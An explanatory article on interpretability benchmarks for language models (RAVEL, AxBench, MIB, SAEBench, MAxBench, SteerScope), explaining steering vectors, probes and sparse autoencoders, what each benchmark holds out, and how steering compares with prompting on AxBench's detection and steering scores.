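# Interpretability benchmarks that test methods on held-out concepts and tasks

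## What do these benchmarks measure, and what exactly is held out?

An interpretability benchmark is a fixed set of data, models and scoring rules that lets researchers compare methods for reading or changing what goes on inside a neural network. Since 2024, several groups have built such benchmarks for language models. Researchers generally use these methods to find where a model carries a given idea, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the country a city lies in, and then to detect or alter that idea. A benchmark scores how well each method does this, preferably on "held-out" material, which played no part in fitting the method. "Held out" can refer to several quite different things, and what a score means depends on which one the testers had in mind.

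### Activations, directions and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama2-7B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token prompt produces about 1.3 million numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. One layer's output can reach the next only through this stream, so Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, call it a bottleneck and search only there. Most later benchmarks also start there.

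Each of the 4,096 numbers typically helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across all the numbers at once. The most popular guess is that a concept corresponds to a direction. Moving the activation one way along that direction would make the concept more present, and moving it the other way would make it less present.

A toy case shows how this works. Suppose activations held three numbers instead of thousands. Over a batch of texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge the average activation is (4, 2, 1), and over texts that don't mention it the average is (1, −2, 1). Subtracting gives (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Researchers call this recipe DiffMean, for difference in means. Now take a fresh activation, h = (1, 0, 2). To read the concept, multiply h and w entry by entry and sum: 0.6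 + 0 + 0 = 0.6, a weak signal. To write the concept in, add a multiple of w:

h′ = h + αw = (1, 0, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4, 4, 2)

The same reading now gives 5.6. It has risen by exactly α, because w has length one, and the third number has not changed. The model continues computing from h′ and, if the direction is a good one, starts writing about the bridge. This is steering, and w is a steering vector. The size of α matters because a small push may do nothing and a large one may ruin the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, set α by multiplying a steering factor, which they vary, by the strongest response to the concept in their detection data.

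A probe also reads a concept from an activation, but it learns its direction by training on labelled examples instead of subtracting two averages. It then turns the reading into a probability. With the same w, the reading of 0.6 would become 65% and the reading of 5.6 would become 99.6%. Training adjusts w until these probabilities match the labels. A good probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

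DiffMean and probes both need someone to name the concept and collect examples first. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, it does this in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

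Here x is the activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f lists how strongly each dictionary entry, or latent, is active, and x̂ approximates x by adding up the matching columns of W_D. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, but it doesn't specify what any latent should mean. The dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained have about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Usually another language model writes a short label for each latent, based on texts on which it is active. The latent's value in f can then be used to detect the labelled concept, and its column of W_D can be used as a steering vector.

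An interchange intervention replaces part of an activation with a value from another run of the same model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. Given "17+25=", the model should answer 42, which by the schoolbook method involves carrying a one, since 7 and 5 make 12. The sum "30+47=" involves no carry. Suppose a method has identified part of the activation as where the model stores the carry. The researcher runs the second sum, copies that part of its activation into the first run, and checks the answer. If the method has found the right place, the model should now answer 32, which is 42 without the carried ten.

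The transplanted values come from a real prompt, so the model does produce them in normal use, whereas it may never produce h + αw for an arbitrary α. Some methods, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), train on these swaps directly. DAS learns a subspace of the activation in which swapping values produces the correct output.

Some concepts may need more than a single direction. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAxBench* that one direction is often enough for refusing a request, which is a yes-or-no matter, while "animals" contains mammals, birds and reptiles, each with many members. Such a concept might occupy a flat region with several dimensions. The days of the week, which have an order and repeat, tend to form a circle. A benchmark that accepts only single directions could not test whether a method finds these shapes.

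### Why researchers wanted shared tests

A researcher might demonstrate a new steering method by finding a direction for a concept, such as a bridge, and adding it while the model answers a question or two. Even if the model mentions the bridge, the method may fail on the next question, or the model may mention the bridge without doing what the user asked. Simply asking the model to mention the bridge might have worked as well. If another group tests a rival method on a different model, with different prompts and scoring, readers can't tell which method is better.

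Wu and colleagues, who built one of these benchmarks, note that earlier tests of steering either used a narrow set of tasks or made the model continue a fixed opening phrase. Mueller and colleagues, who built another, object that each paper invents its own comparisons. Their example is "faithfulness", a standard score in work on circuits (subsets of a model's parts that supposedly perform a task). Some papers use it for parts that help the model do the task, and others for parts that have any effect, good or bad.

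Karvonen and colleagues have a similar complaint about SAEs, whose designers mostly competed on how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. They imagine an SAE with an infinite dictionary that uses exactly one latent for each activation. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything. The example is extreme, but it shows that reconstruction accuracy can improve without anyone understanding the model better.

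The benchmarks that followed measure different abilities, so a method can do well on one and badly on another without contradiction.

AxBench tests detection and steering for 500 concepts taken from published labels of SAE latents. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that express each concept. For detection, a method must tell these texts from others. For steering, an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

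Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, take their concepts from the same 500 but also measure steering's other effects. Their suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics and includes existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training). If a model had learned to mention the bridge but become worse at arithmetic, its AxBench score would not reflect the decline.

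MAxBench covers concepts that have many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. A method first proposes a region of activation space for the concept. Appapogu and colleagues then draw random points from the region, push the model's activations towards each point, and check whether the outputs stay within the concept (exclusivity) and range over all of it (completeness). A region for "animals" that produced only dogs would be exclusive but not complete.

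RAVEL and MIB test whether a method can locate information or computation inside a model. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues gave Llama2-7B prompts such as "Paris is in the continent of" and swapped in part of the activation from "Tokyo is a large city". If the method has found the part that carries the continent, the model should answer "Asia". The model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same swap, which is harder to achieve. MIB has one track for finding variables inside a calculation, such as the carry in addition, and another for finding circuits. SAEBench grades only SAEs, on eight metrics, including an adapted version of RAVEL.

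### What a test can hold out

The mildest held-out tests withhold examples from training. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a profession from a short biography. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the SAE's latents with 4,000 examples and score it on another 1,000. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues use 144 training examples per concept and about 72 to test detection. They made the test examples harder than the training ones by adding passages that use a related word in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, such a passage might be about the card game, and a method that had only learned to react to the word "bridge" would misclassify it.

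Steering benchmarks should hold out instructions. Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public collection of user requests, and try 14 steering factors on them. They use five instructions to choose the best factor for that concept and the other five to score the method. Without this split, every method would be scored on the luckiest of 14 attempts. Appapogu and colleagues likewise tune on five prompts and test on five others. Yang and colleagues are less strict. They pick a single factor per method using all of their English test prompts, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

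RAVEL can hold out either entities or prompt templates. In its Entity setting, half of the cities are used for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, while the templates stay the same. The full set has 3,552 cities, which leaves several hundred that the method was not trained on, even after Huang and colleagues drop the prompts that the model gets wrong. The Context setting keeps the cities the same and splits the templates in the same proportions, so the method is tested on familiar cities, such as Paris, in new sentences. In both settings, the attribute being tested, such as "country", also appears in training.

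MAxBench uses ten splits for concepts such as animals. Five leave out individual entities. The other five leave out an entire category, so a method might have to recover the region for animals without having seen any reptiles. This comes close to holding out a concept, but the method still trains on the concept of animals.

The main AxBench setting covers 500 concepts and holds out the test passages and the instructions used to score steering, but not the concepts themselves. A supervised method tested on the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, has already trained on 72 texts that express that concept and 72 that don't. A high score therefore means that the method can learn a named concept from a small labelled set and apply it to new text. That is probably what someone with a single concept in mind needs, but it is no evidence of how the method would perform on concepts for which it has no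 examples.

DiffMean and probes can't be tested on a held-out concept, because they need examples of the concept to find a direction. Such a test needs a method that accepts a description of the concept in words. Yang and colleagues describe two of these, HyperSteer and FLAS, each of which trains one network across many concepts to produce the intervention from the text of the request. Later work on networks of this kind does hold out whole concepts, training on one list and testing on another. This is a much harder test for a steering method, but not for a prompt, which doesn't need examples. SAEs fit neither category well. They see no labelled examples of a concept during training, but AxBench drew its concepts from the labels of SAE latents, so the dictionary nominally contains an entry for every concept in the test.

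A benchmark could also hold out tasks. MIB doesn't do so in the strict sense, since each of its four tasks comes with training data. But Mueller and colleagues chose the tasks with a related worry in mind, that methods developed on the same examples may come to suit those examples. Researchers have long used two of the tasks. One is two-digit arithmetic, and the other is sentence completion in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping, John gives away an apple, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. The other two are multiple-choice tasks that researchers had hardly studied with these methods, so they help test whether the methods also work on less familiar tasks.

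Benchmarks can also vary the language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering in different languages, notes that AxBench and MIB test steering only in English. SteerScope fits every method on English data and then gives the model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, changing the language of the request but not the concept.

All these precautions weaken once the test data are public, because developers can then tune their methods to the data, even unintentionally. MIB therefore has a public and a private test set for each task. For the private set, developers upload their circuits, or the locations and features they have found, and the organisers' system scores them. In the task with Mary and John, the private set also contains names and objects that appear in none of the public training or test data, so it holds out entities as well.

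None of the six main benchmarks holds out a model. A direction found in one model has no meaning in another, so researchers fit each method again for each model, and Huang and colleagues advise rerunning RAVEL before choosing a method for a new model. RAVEL and the variable track of MIB also discard prompts that the model answers wrongly. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they cover only how a model produces correct answers.

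### What the methods have to beat

A score on held-out material still needs a baseline for comparison. For steering, the obvious baseline is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Wu and colleagues have a language model write that request, and Yang and colleagues also try a fixed sentence with the concept filled in. For detection, Wu and colleagues include a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the word counts in a passage and none of the model's activations. If it does well, the passages are easy to tell apart by vocabulary, and a method that reads activations deserves less credit for doing equally well.

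The simplest baseline for an interchange intervention is to copy the entire activation. This carries over everything the activation encodes about Tokyo, so it may well change the continent, but it can't selectively preserve the language. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues use a baseline that assigns each connection in the model a random importance. Karvonen and colleagues compare SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In their classification tasks, they also compare SAEs with the raw residual stream activations.

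| Benchmark | Question asked | Models | What is held out | Simplest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (2024), Huang and colleagues | Can a method change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone? | Llama2-7B | Entities, or prompt templates | Copying the whole activation |
| AxBench (2025), Wu and colleagues | Can a method detect a concept, and steer a model towards it? | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Examples, and half of the ten instructions; not concepts | Bag of words (detection); prompting (steering) |
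| MIB (2025), Mueller and colleagues | Which parts of a model perform a task, and where does it keep intermediate variables? | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small | Examples, including a private test set; new names in one task | Random circuits; copying the whole activation |
| SAEBench (2025), Karvonen and colleagues | How good is an SAE on eight different measures? | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M; Gemma-2-9B for some SAEs | Examples | PCA; raw residual-stream numbers |
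| MAxBench (2026), Appapogu and colleagues | Does a method recover all of a many-valued concept, and nothing else? | Gemma-3-1B and 27B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-4B | Entities or a whole category within a concept; test prompts | Prompting |
| SteerScope (2026), Yang and colleagues | What does steering change besides its target, and does the effect last in other languages? | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Four prompt languages | Prompting with a fixed sentence |

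## Can steering a model's activations control its writing as well as a prompt does?

Steering did worse than prompting on AxBench when Wu and colleagues published the benchmark in January 2025. They used each method to make a model include a chosen concept in its answers to ordinary requests. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, the best method that adds a single direction to the activations averaged 0.543, and sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165. The gap comes partly from how steering affects the model and partly from how the test measures success.

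### From an SAE label to a test

The concepts are short labels, hosted on the website Neuronpedia, for latents in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels at each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned version of both models.

GPT-4o mini first classifies each concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics. This matters for a concept such as a syntax error, where the examples should contain broken code, not prose about it. GPT-4o mini then creates 72 positive examples by answering instructions from that genre and working the concept into each answer. For the 72 negative examples, Wu and colleagues draw instructions from all three genres and let the Gemma model answer them normally. Every concept shares the same negatives, which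 saves money. Each example costs less than $0.00006, so the training set for a concept costs under a cent.

GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the two sets differ in author as well as in concept. A direction that separates them may encode some of GPT-4o mini's style as well as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their rerun of the protocol by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both answers to each instruction.

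The steering test uses ten instructions and 14 steering factors, which produces 140 responses per concept, or 70,000 for each method at each site. Each response is up to 128 tokens long. Only the five instructions reserved for scoring count towards the result, which leaves 2,500 scored responses. The steering methods have an advantage because the same judge picks their best factor and gives the final score, while prompting and fine-tuning have no factor to choose, so each is tried only once.

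### How the judge scores a response

GPT-4o mini is also the judge, and it gives each of the three ratings in answer to a separate question. Yang and colleagues reuse existing wording for these questions and print it in full. The concept question is only whether the concept appears, regardless of grammar or logic. The instruction question is whether the response is on the topic of the request, so a wrong answer about the right topic can still get a 2. The fluency question leaves out completeness, which is sensible because many responses stop mid-sentence at the 128th token.

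With C, I and F for the three ratings, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

Suppose a user asks for an omelette recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A fluent response that mentions the bridge throughout but is only loosely about omelettes might get 2 for the concept, 1 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency. Its score is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent essay on the bridge with nothing about omelettes gets 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. A perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge, as a method with no effect might produce, also scores 0.

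This formula can only give a score of 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. No score falls between 0 and 1, so a low average must come mostly from zeros.

Wu and colleagues checked the judge against five people, who each rated 30 steered responses. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's ratings, and the people's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses a different statistic and reports agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o mini and a single annotator on 50 outputs. Both checks are small, but they suggest that the judge is about as good as one more human rater and that human raters don't agree very closely on this task.

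### Four ways to find a direction

Most of the steering methods in AxBench finish with the same edit, h′ = h + αw, and differ in where w comes from.

DiffMean computes w by subtracting one average from another, as in the earlier bridge example. The procedure doesn't test how adding w affects what the model writes.

For an SAE latent, AxBench uses the encoder vector to detect and the decoder vector to steer:

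detection: σ(h · w_enc + b_enc)

steering: h′ = h + α w_dec

Here σ is the SAE's activation function, which sets weak responses to zero. For SAEs, the strongest response used to calculate α comes from Neuronpedia's records. Some earlier work used "clamping", which fixes the latent at a chosen value instead of adding to its current value. An independent steering experiment, *the eiffel tower llama*, found clamping more effective and notes that this contradicts AxBench's result for the Gemma models.

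The supervised steering vector, or SSV, learns w from the writing itself. During training the edit is simply h′ = h + w, and training adjusts w to make the positive responses as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log P(y_t | earlier tokens, instruction; h′)

where y_t is the t-th token of the response. This is ordinary language-model training, except that the model's own weights stay fixed and only w changes.

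ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, tries to learn one direction that both detects and steers. It belongs to a family of methods called representation fine-tuning, from *ReFT* (2024). For each token i in a text, the method takes a reading, averages the k highest readings, and adds that much of w to every token:

a_i = ReLU(h_i · w)

h′_i = h_i + m w, where m is the mean of the k largest readings

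Training minimises the usual language-modelling loss under this edit, plus a penalty λ times the sum of all the readings outside the top k.

In the earlier bridge example, the direction w is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose a text has four tokens whose products with w are 5.6, 2.4, 0.6 and −1. ReLU turns the last one into 0. With k = 2, m is (5.6 + 2.4)/2 = 4, so every token's activation moves by 4w = (2.4, 3.2, 0). The penalty is 0.6λ. A text about the bridge should thus produce a strong push that helps the model predict more text about the bridge, while a text about something else should produce almost none. The penalty helps keep w from responding a little to everything. Yang and colleagues use k = 8 and λ = 0.005 in their rerun.

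At test time ReFT-r1 drops m, which depends on the text, and uses the same fixed α as DiffMean. It has no labels for individual tokens, only for whether a whole response contains the concept, which is why Wu and colleagues call it weakly supervised.

They also steer with the direction a probe learns and with two directions from PCA. One is the direction in which positive activations vary most. The other, used in linear artificial tomography (LAT), is the main direction among differences between random pairs of activations.

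### What prompting and fine-tuning do instead

For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues ask a language model for an instruction, which can include examples, that makes responses mention the concept even if it "seems out of context". They put this instruction before the user's request. They don't try several versions and keep the best one, so prompting might be able to score higher than 0.894. The prompt also doesn't use any of the 144 training examples.

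The three fine-tuning baselines train on the 72 positive responses and ignore the negatives. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. It takes so much compute that Wu and colleagues ran it only on Gemma-2-2B and for 20 concepts, which leaves 100 scored responses per site. LoRA keeps the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, so it has far fewer numbers to learn.

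LoReFT is a less obvious case because it edits activations. In the notation of *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), with capitals for matrices, the edit is:

h′ = h + U(Wᵀh + b − Uᵀh)

The product Uᵀh gives the activation's position in a small subspace as a short list of numbers, four in the version that Yang and colleagues run. LoReFT replaces those four numbers with four others, Wᵀh + b, calculated from the same activation. The change can therefore differ between a question about cooking and one about tax, while αw is the same for both. Yang and colleagues apply the edit in four layers, at the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. Across those layers, LoReFT has at least thirty times as many learned parameters as a single direction.

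Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline and show its score in grey with the other fine-tuning scores. It could equally count as steering, since it changes activations as the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Counting it as steering would give a rather different answer to this section's question, at least for the small model.

### The scores

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
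|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
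| SAE, latent chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting doesn't act at any particular layer, but its score differs between columns because each site has its own list of concepts.

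A response with no zero ratings scores at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered responses got a zero on at least one of the three ratings. The same is true of at least 76% of DiffMean responses and at least a tenth of prompted ones. A typical response steered with an SAE latent on AxBench therefore shows no sign of the concept, doesn't address the question, or isn't fluent, rather than being only slightly worse than a prompted response.

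Wu and colleagues also compare each method with SAEs concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting has a win rate of 94.5% and ReFT-r1 has 81.8%. DiffMean has only 58.7%, and 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model. Ties are probably common, since many scores are zero. DiffMean does beat SAEs, but by much less than the ratio of their average scores suggests.

SSV does worst, which is odd because it is the one simple method that trains directly on the desired writing. Yang and colleagues got a much better result from it at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, where it scores 0.001 in AxBench. They found that SSV raised the concept rating by 0.706, more than twice as much as DiffMean did.

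The difference may come from how Wu and colleagues set up the method. They chose the training settings by detection accuracy, which doesn't necessarily favour good steering. They also left SSV's vector at whatever length training gave it. If the usual rule for α applied, doubling that length would double the reading and make the push four times as strong. SSV's last place therefore seems specific to this implementation.

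### Why ReFT-r1 falls behind on the larger model

Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 competitive in their paper's abstract. That description fits the result at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where ReFT-r1 achieves 91% of prompting's score. It achieves 70% at layer 20, and 59% and 37% at two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

ReFT-r1 did only slightly worse on the larger model, though, with its average over the two sites falling from 0.57 to 0.52, while prompting's rose from 0.71 to 1.07. The larger model seems to be better at fitting an odd request into a sensible answer, which helps prompting more than it helps adding the same vector to each token. Some of prompting's rise might come from easier concepts, since the two models have different lists, but LoRA's score didn't rise and LoReFT's rose only a little.

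*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with other methods. Steering became less effective as models grew, and in instruction-tuned models it produced barely more concept-related text than no steering. Those models kept following the user's instructions instead. Post-training may therefore favor prompting over steering, both by making prompts work better and by making models harder to steer. However, a later method than ReFT-r1, HyperSteer, scores slightly higher than prompting on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods, at the two sites with results for both.

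### Why pushing harder doesn't help

When steering is too weak to bring the concept into the text, the steering factor can be increased, but Wu and colleagues found that this lowers the instruction rating for every method. At the later layer of each model, the concept rating rises fairly steadily as the factor grows. At the earlier layer it rises and then falls, perhaps because the damage passes through more layers and eventually makes even the concept unrecognisable.

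One reason for the trade-off is that a transformer rescales activations to a standard size before each layer uses them, so the relative size of the numbers matters. In the toy example, h was (1, 0, 2) and w was (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the third number represents what the user asked about. Steering leaves it at 2, but the length of the whole vector grows from 2.2 to 6 when α is 5, and to 20.7 when α is 20. After rescaling to length one, the third number is 0.89 without steering, 0.33 when α is 5, and 0.10 when α is 20. The next layer still receives the user's question, but as a weak signal beside a much stronger one about bridges. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and w overlaps with many things besides its concept, which makes the problem worse.

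*Steerable by Design* (2026) shows this clearly with DiffMean on a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older open model. At a steering factor of 0.2, the concept rating is 0.50 and the harmonic mean of the other two ratings is 1.01. At 0.4, the concept rating rises to 0.82, but the harmonic mean falls to 0.25. At 4, the harmonic mean is 0.04 and the concept rating is higher still. The text is no longer language by then, but the judge still detects traces of the concept in it, so the concept rating alone would make this look like the best steering.

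The range between steering too weakly and too strongly is narrow. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, the best strength was around half the typical size of an activation at the steered layer, and it was hard to find one value that worked across prompts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) studies the same trade-off mathematically in a simplified transformer, and notes that such theory is still scarce.

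Choosing a better direction does help. At any given instruction rating, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating of the single-direction methods that Wu and colleagues compared. Yang and colleagues give the separate changes in the three ratings on Gemma-2-2B, for 50 concepts and with one factor per method:

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss in instruction rating | Loss in fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
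| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| SSV | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| DiffMean | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

LoRA and LoReFT both put more of the concept into the text than prompting does, but prompting is better at leaving the answer intact. LoRA and LoReFT may have learned some of their faults from the training data, since the template for positive examples calls for the concept even if the result "is not fully coherent". LoReFT loses little fluency even though it edits activations. It edits them only at tokens in the prompt, whereas ReFT-r1 and DiffMean edit them at every new token.

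Yang and colleagues then go beyond the three ratings and average the damage over eleven measures, including knowledge, mathematics and safety. None of the activation steering methods they tested on the two Gemma models got more of the concept into the text than prompting without also doing more damage. This result hardly depends on how the measures are weighted. It held for more than 99% of a million random sets of weights.

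### Why a good detector can be a bad steering vector

The comparison may be unfair to the SAE, because DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 all learn from 144 labelled examples, while the SAE relies on a latent whose published label may be poor. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues measured how well each latent's strongest activation in each training text separated positive from negative texts. They then steered with the latent that separated them best.

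This made SAEs far better at detection, but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The selection uses only the encoder vector, while steering uses the decoder vector. A latent chosen because it responds reliably whenever the bridge comes up in a text might therefore still have little influence on which words the model writes next.

The same thing happens without an SAE. The probe is among the best detectors in AxBench but nearly the worst at steering, with a score of 0.098. A classifier can score well by using any pattern that separates the two sets of texts, even one the model doesn't use when it writes. DiffMean detects about as well as the probe and steers more than twice as well, so detection accuracy is a poor guide to steering even among methods that use the same data and make the same kind of edit. ReFT-r1 is good at both, presumably because its training takes into account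 the effect on the model's writing.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, choose and label SAE latents with a different supervised procedure and come close to LoRA's score on AxBench, so the failure of this one selection rule doesn't settle how well SAEs can steer.

### When a prompt is not enough

Steering saves little computation compared with prompting, although researchers often recommend it for its efficiency. Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, makes this case in *On representation steering* (2025) with estimates for a typical model of 7 billion parameters. A long steering prompt of 400 tokens adds 1.56% to the computation for each new token in a 512-token context, 0.24% at 4,096 tokens, and 0.06% at 16,384. A steering vector adds about 0.0002%. Memory is a slightly better reason to use steering. In a 4,096-token context, a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of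 the memory that the model uses for the context, and a vector takes up about 0.02%.

A stronger reason to steer is that some goals are hard to achieve by prompting. AxBench's main test has the model add something harmless, which instruction-tuned models are good at. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* finds that prompting and fine-tuning beat steering at adding concepts, as on AxBench, but do worse than steering at removing them. For example, steering usually reduced toxicity at least mildly.

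Users can also write messages that override a prompt's instruction not to discuss a topic. Wu reports that RePS, a later steering method, resists such attacks in cases where prompting fails.

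## Can sparse autoencoders detect a concept better than a simple classifier?

In most tests so far, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have not detected concepts better than simple classifiers. They come much closer to simple methods at detecting a concept than at steering a model towards it, but only when someone uses labelled examples to choose the SAE latent. A researcher with those examples can also train a probe or subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and either usually works slightly better.

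### What SAE training rewards

An SAE's encoder and decoder train together, without labels, to reduce a single loss. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the general form of this loss. With the simplest penalty it is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the latent values f_j and is weighted by λ. The dictionary's directions normally have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

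Suppose a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge adds (3, 4, 0) to an activation. A latent for bridges with direction (1, 0, 0) and a latent for San Francisco with direction (0, 1, 0) can rebuild this exactly with values of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) can do it with a value of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If the Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned often enough, training will tend to produce a separate latent for it. The latent for bridges may then stay at zero in texts about this particular bridge, which makes it a poor detector of bridges. Researchers call this absorption, and because of it Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is missing.

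The GemmaScope SAEs in AxBench use a penalty that counts active latents instead of adding up their values. They also set any latent value below a learned threshold to zero. The incentive is much the same, since activating one latent adds a smaller penalty than activating two.

### How to score a detector

To use a latent as a detector, Wu and colleagues compute its value at every token of a passage and take the highest as the passage's score. They measure how well these scores rank passages using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

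For example, suppose two passages about the Golden Gate Bridge score 5.6 and 0.6, and two passages about other things score 2.4 and 0. Pairing each bridge passage with each of the others gives four pairs, and the bridge passage scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. If an SAE's threshold turns the 0.6 into 0, one of those three pairs becomes a tie and the AUROC falls to 0.625.

AUROC doesn't reflect how a concept's rarity affects a detector's usefulness. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so Wu and colleagues ran a second test with 3,600 extra negative examples, which left about 1% positives. They scored it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that contain the concept) and recall (the share of passages with the concept that the detector flags). Suppose a detector flags 30 of 36 positives and 2% of negatives. Increasing the negatives from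 36 to 3,636 raises its false alarms from about one to about 73 and lowers its F1 from 0.90 to 0.43.

### Detection on AxBench

The table gives averages over the same four sites as in the steering test.

| Method | AUROC | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
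| SAE, latent chosen from labelled data | 0.917 | – | – |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| SAE, latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The top three AUROC scores don't differ significantly. Given one passage that contains the concept and one that doesn't, DiffMean ranks them in the wrong order about 1 time in 17. The SAE latent chosen from labelled data does so 1 time in 12, and the latent with the published label 3 times in 10. The published-label latents also do badly on F1, scoring only 0.74 on the balanced set, where labelling every passage positive would score 0.67.

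Choosing the latent from labelled data closes 90% of the AUROC gap between SAEs and DiffMean. An SAE usually seems to contain a latent that responds to the concept, but often under a different label. AxBench's concepts come from those same labels, so the labels must often be wrong or too narrow. Wu and colleagues say that the labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

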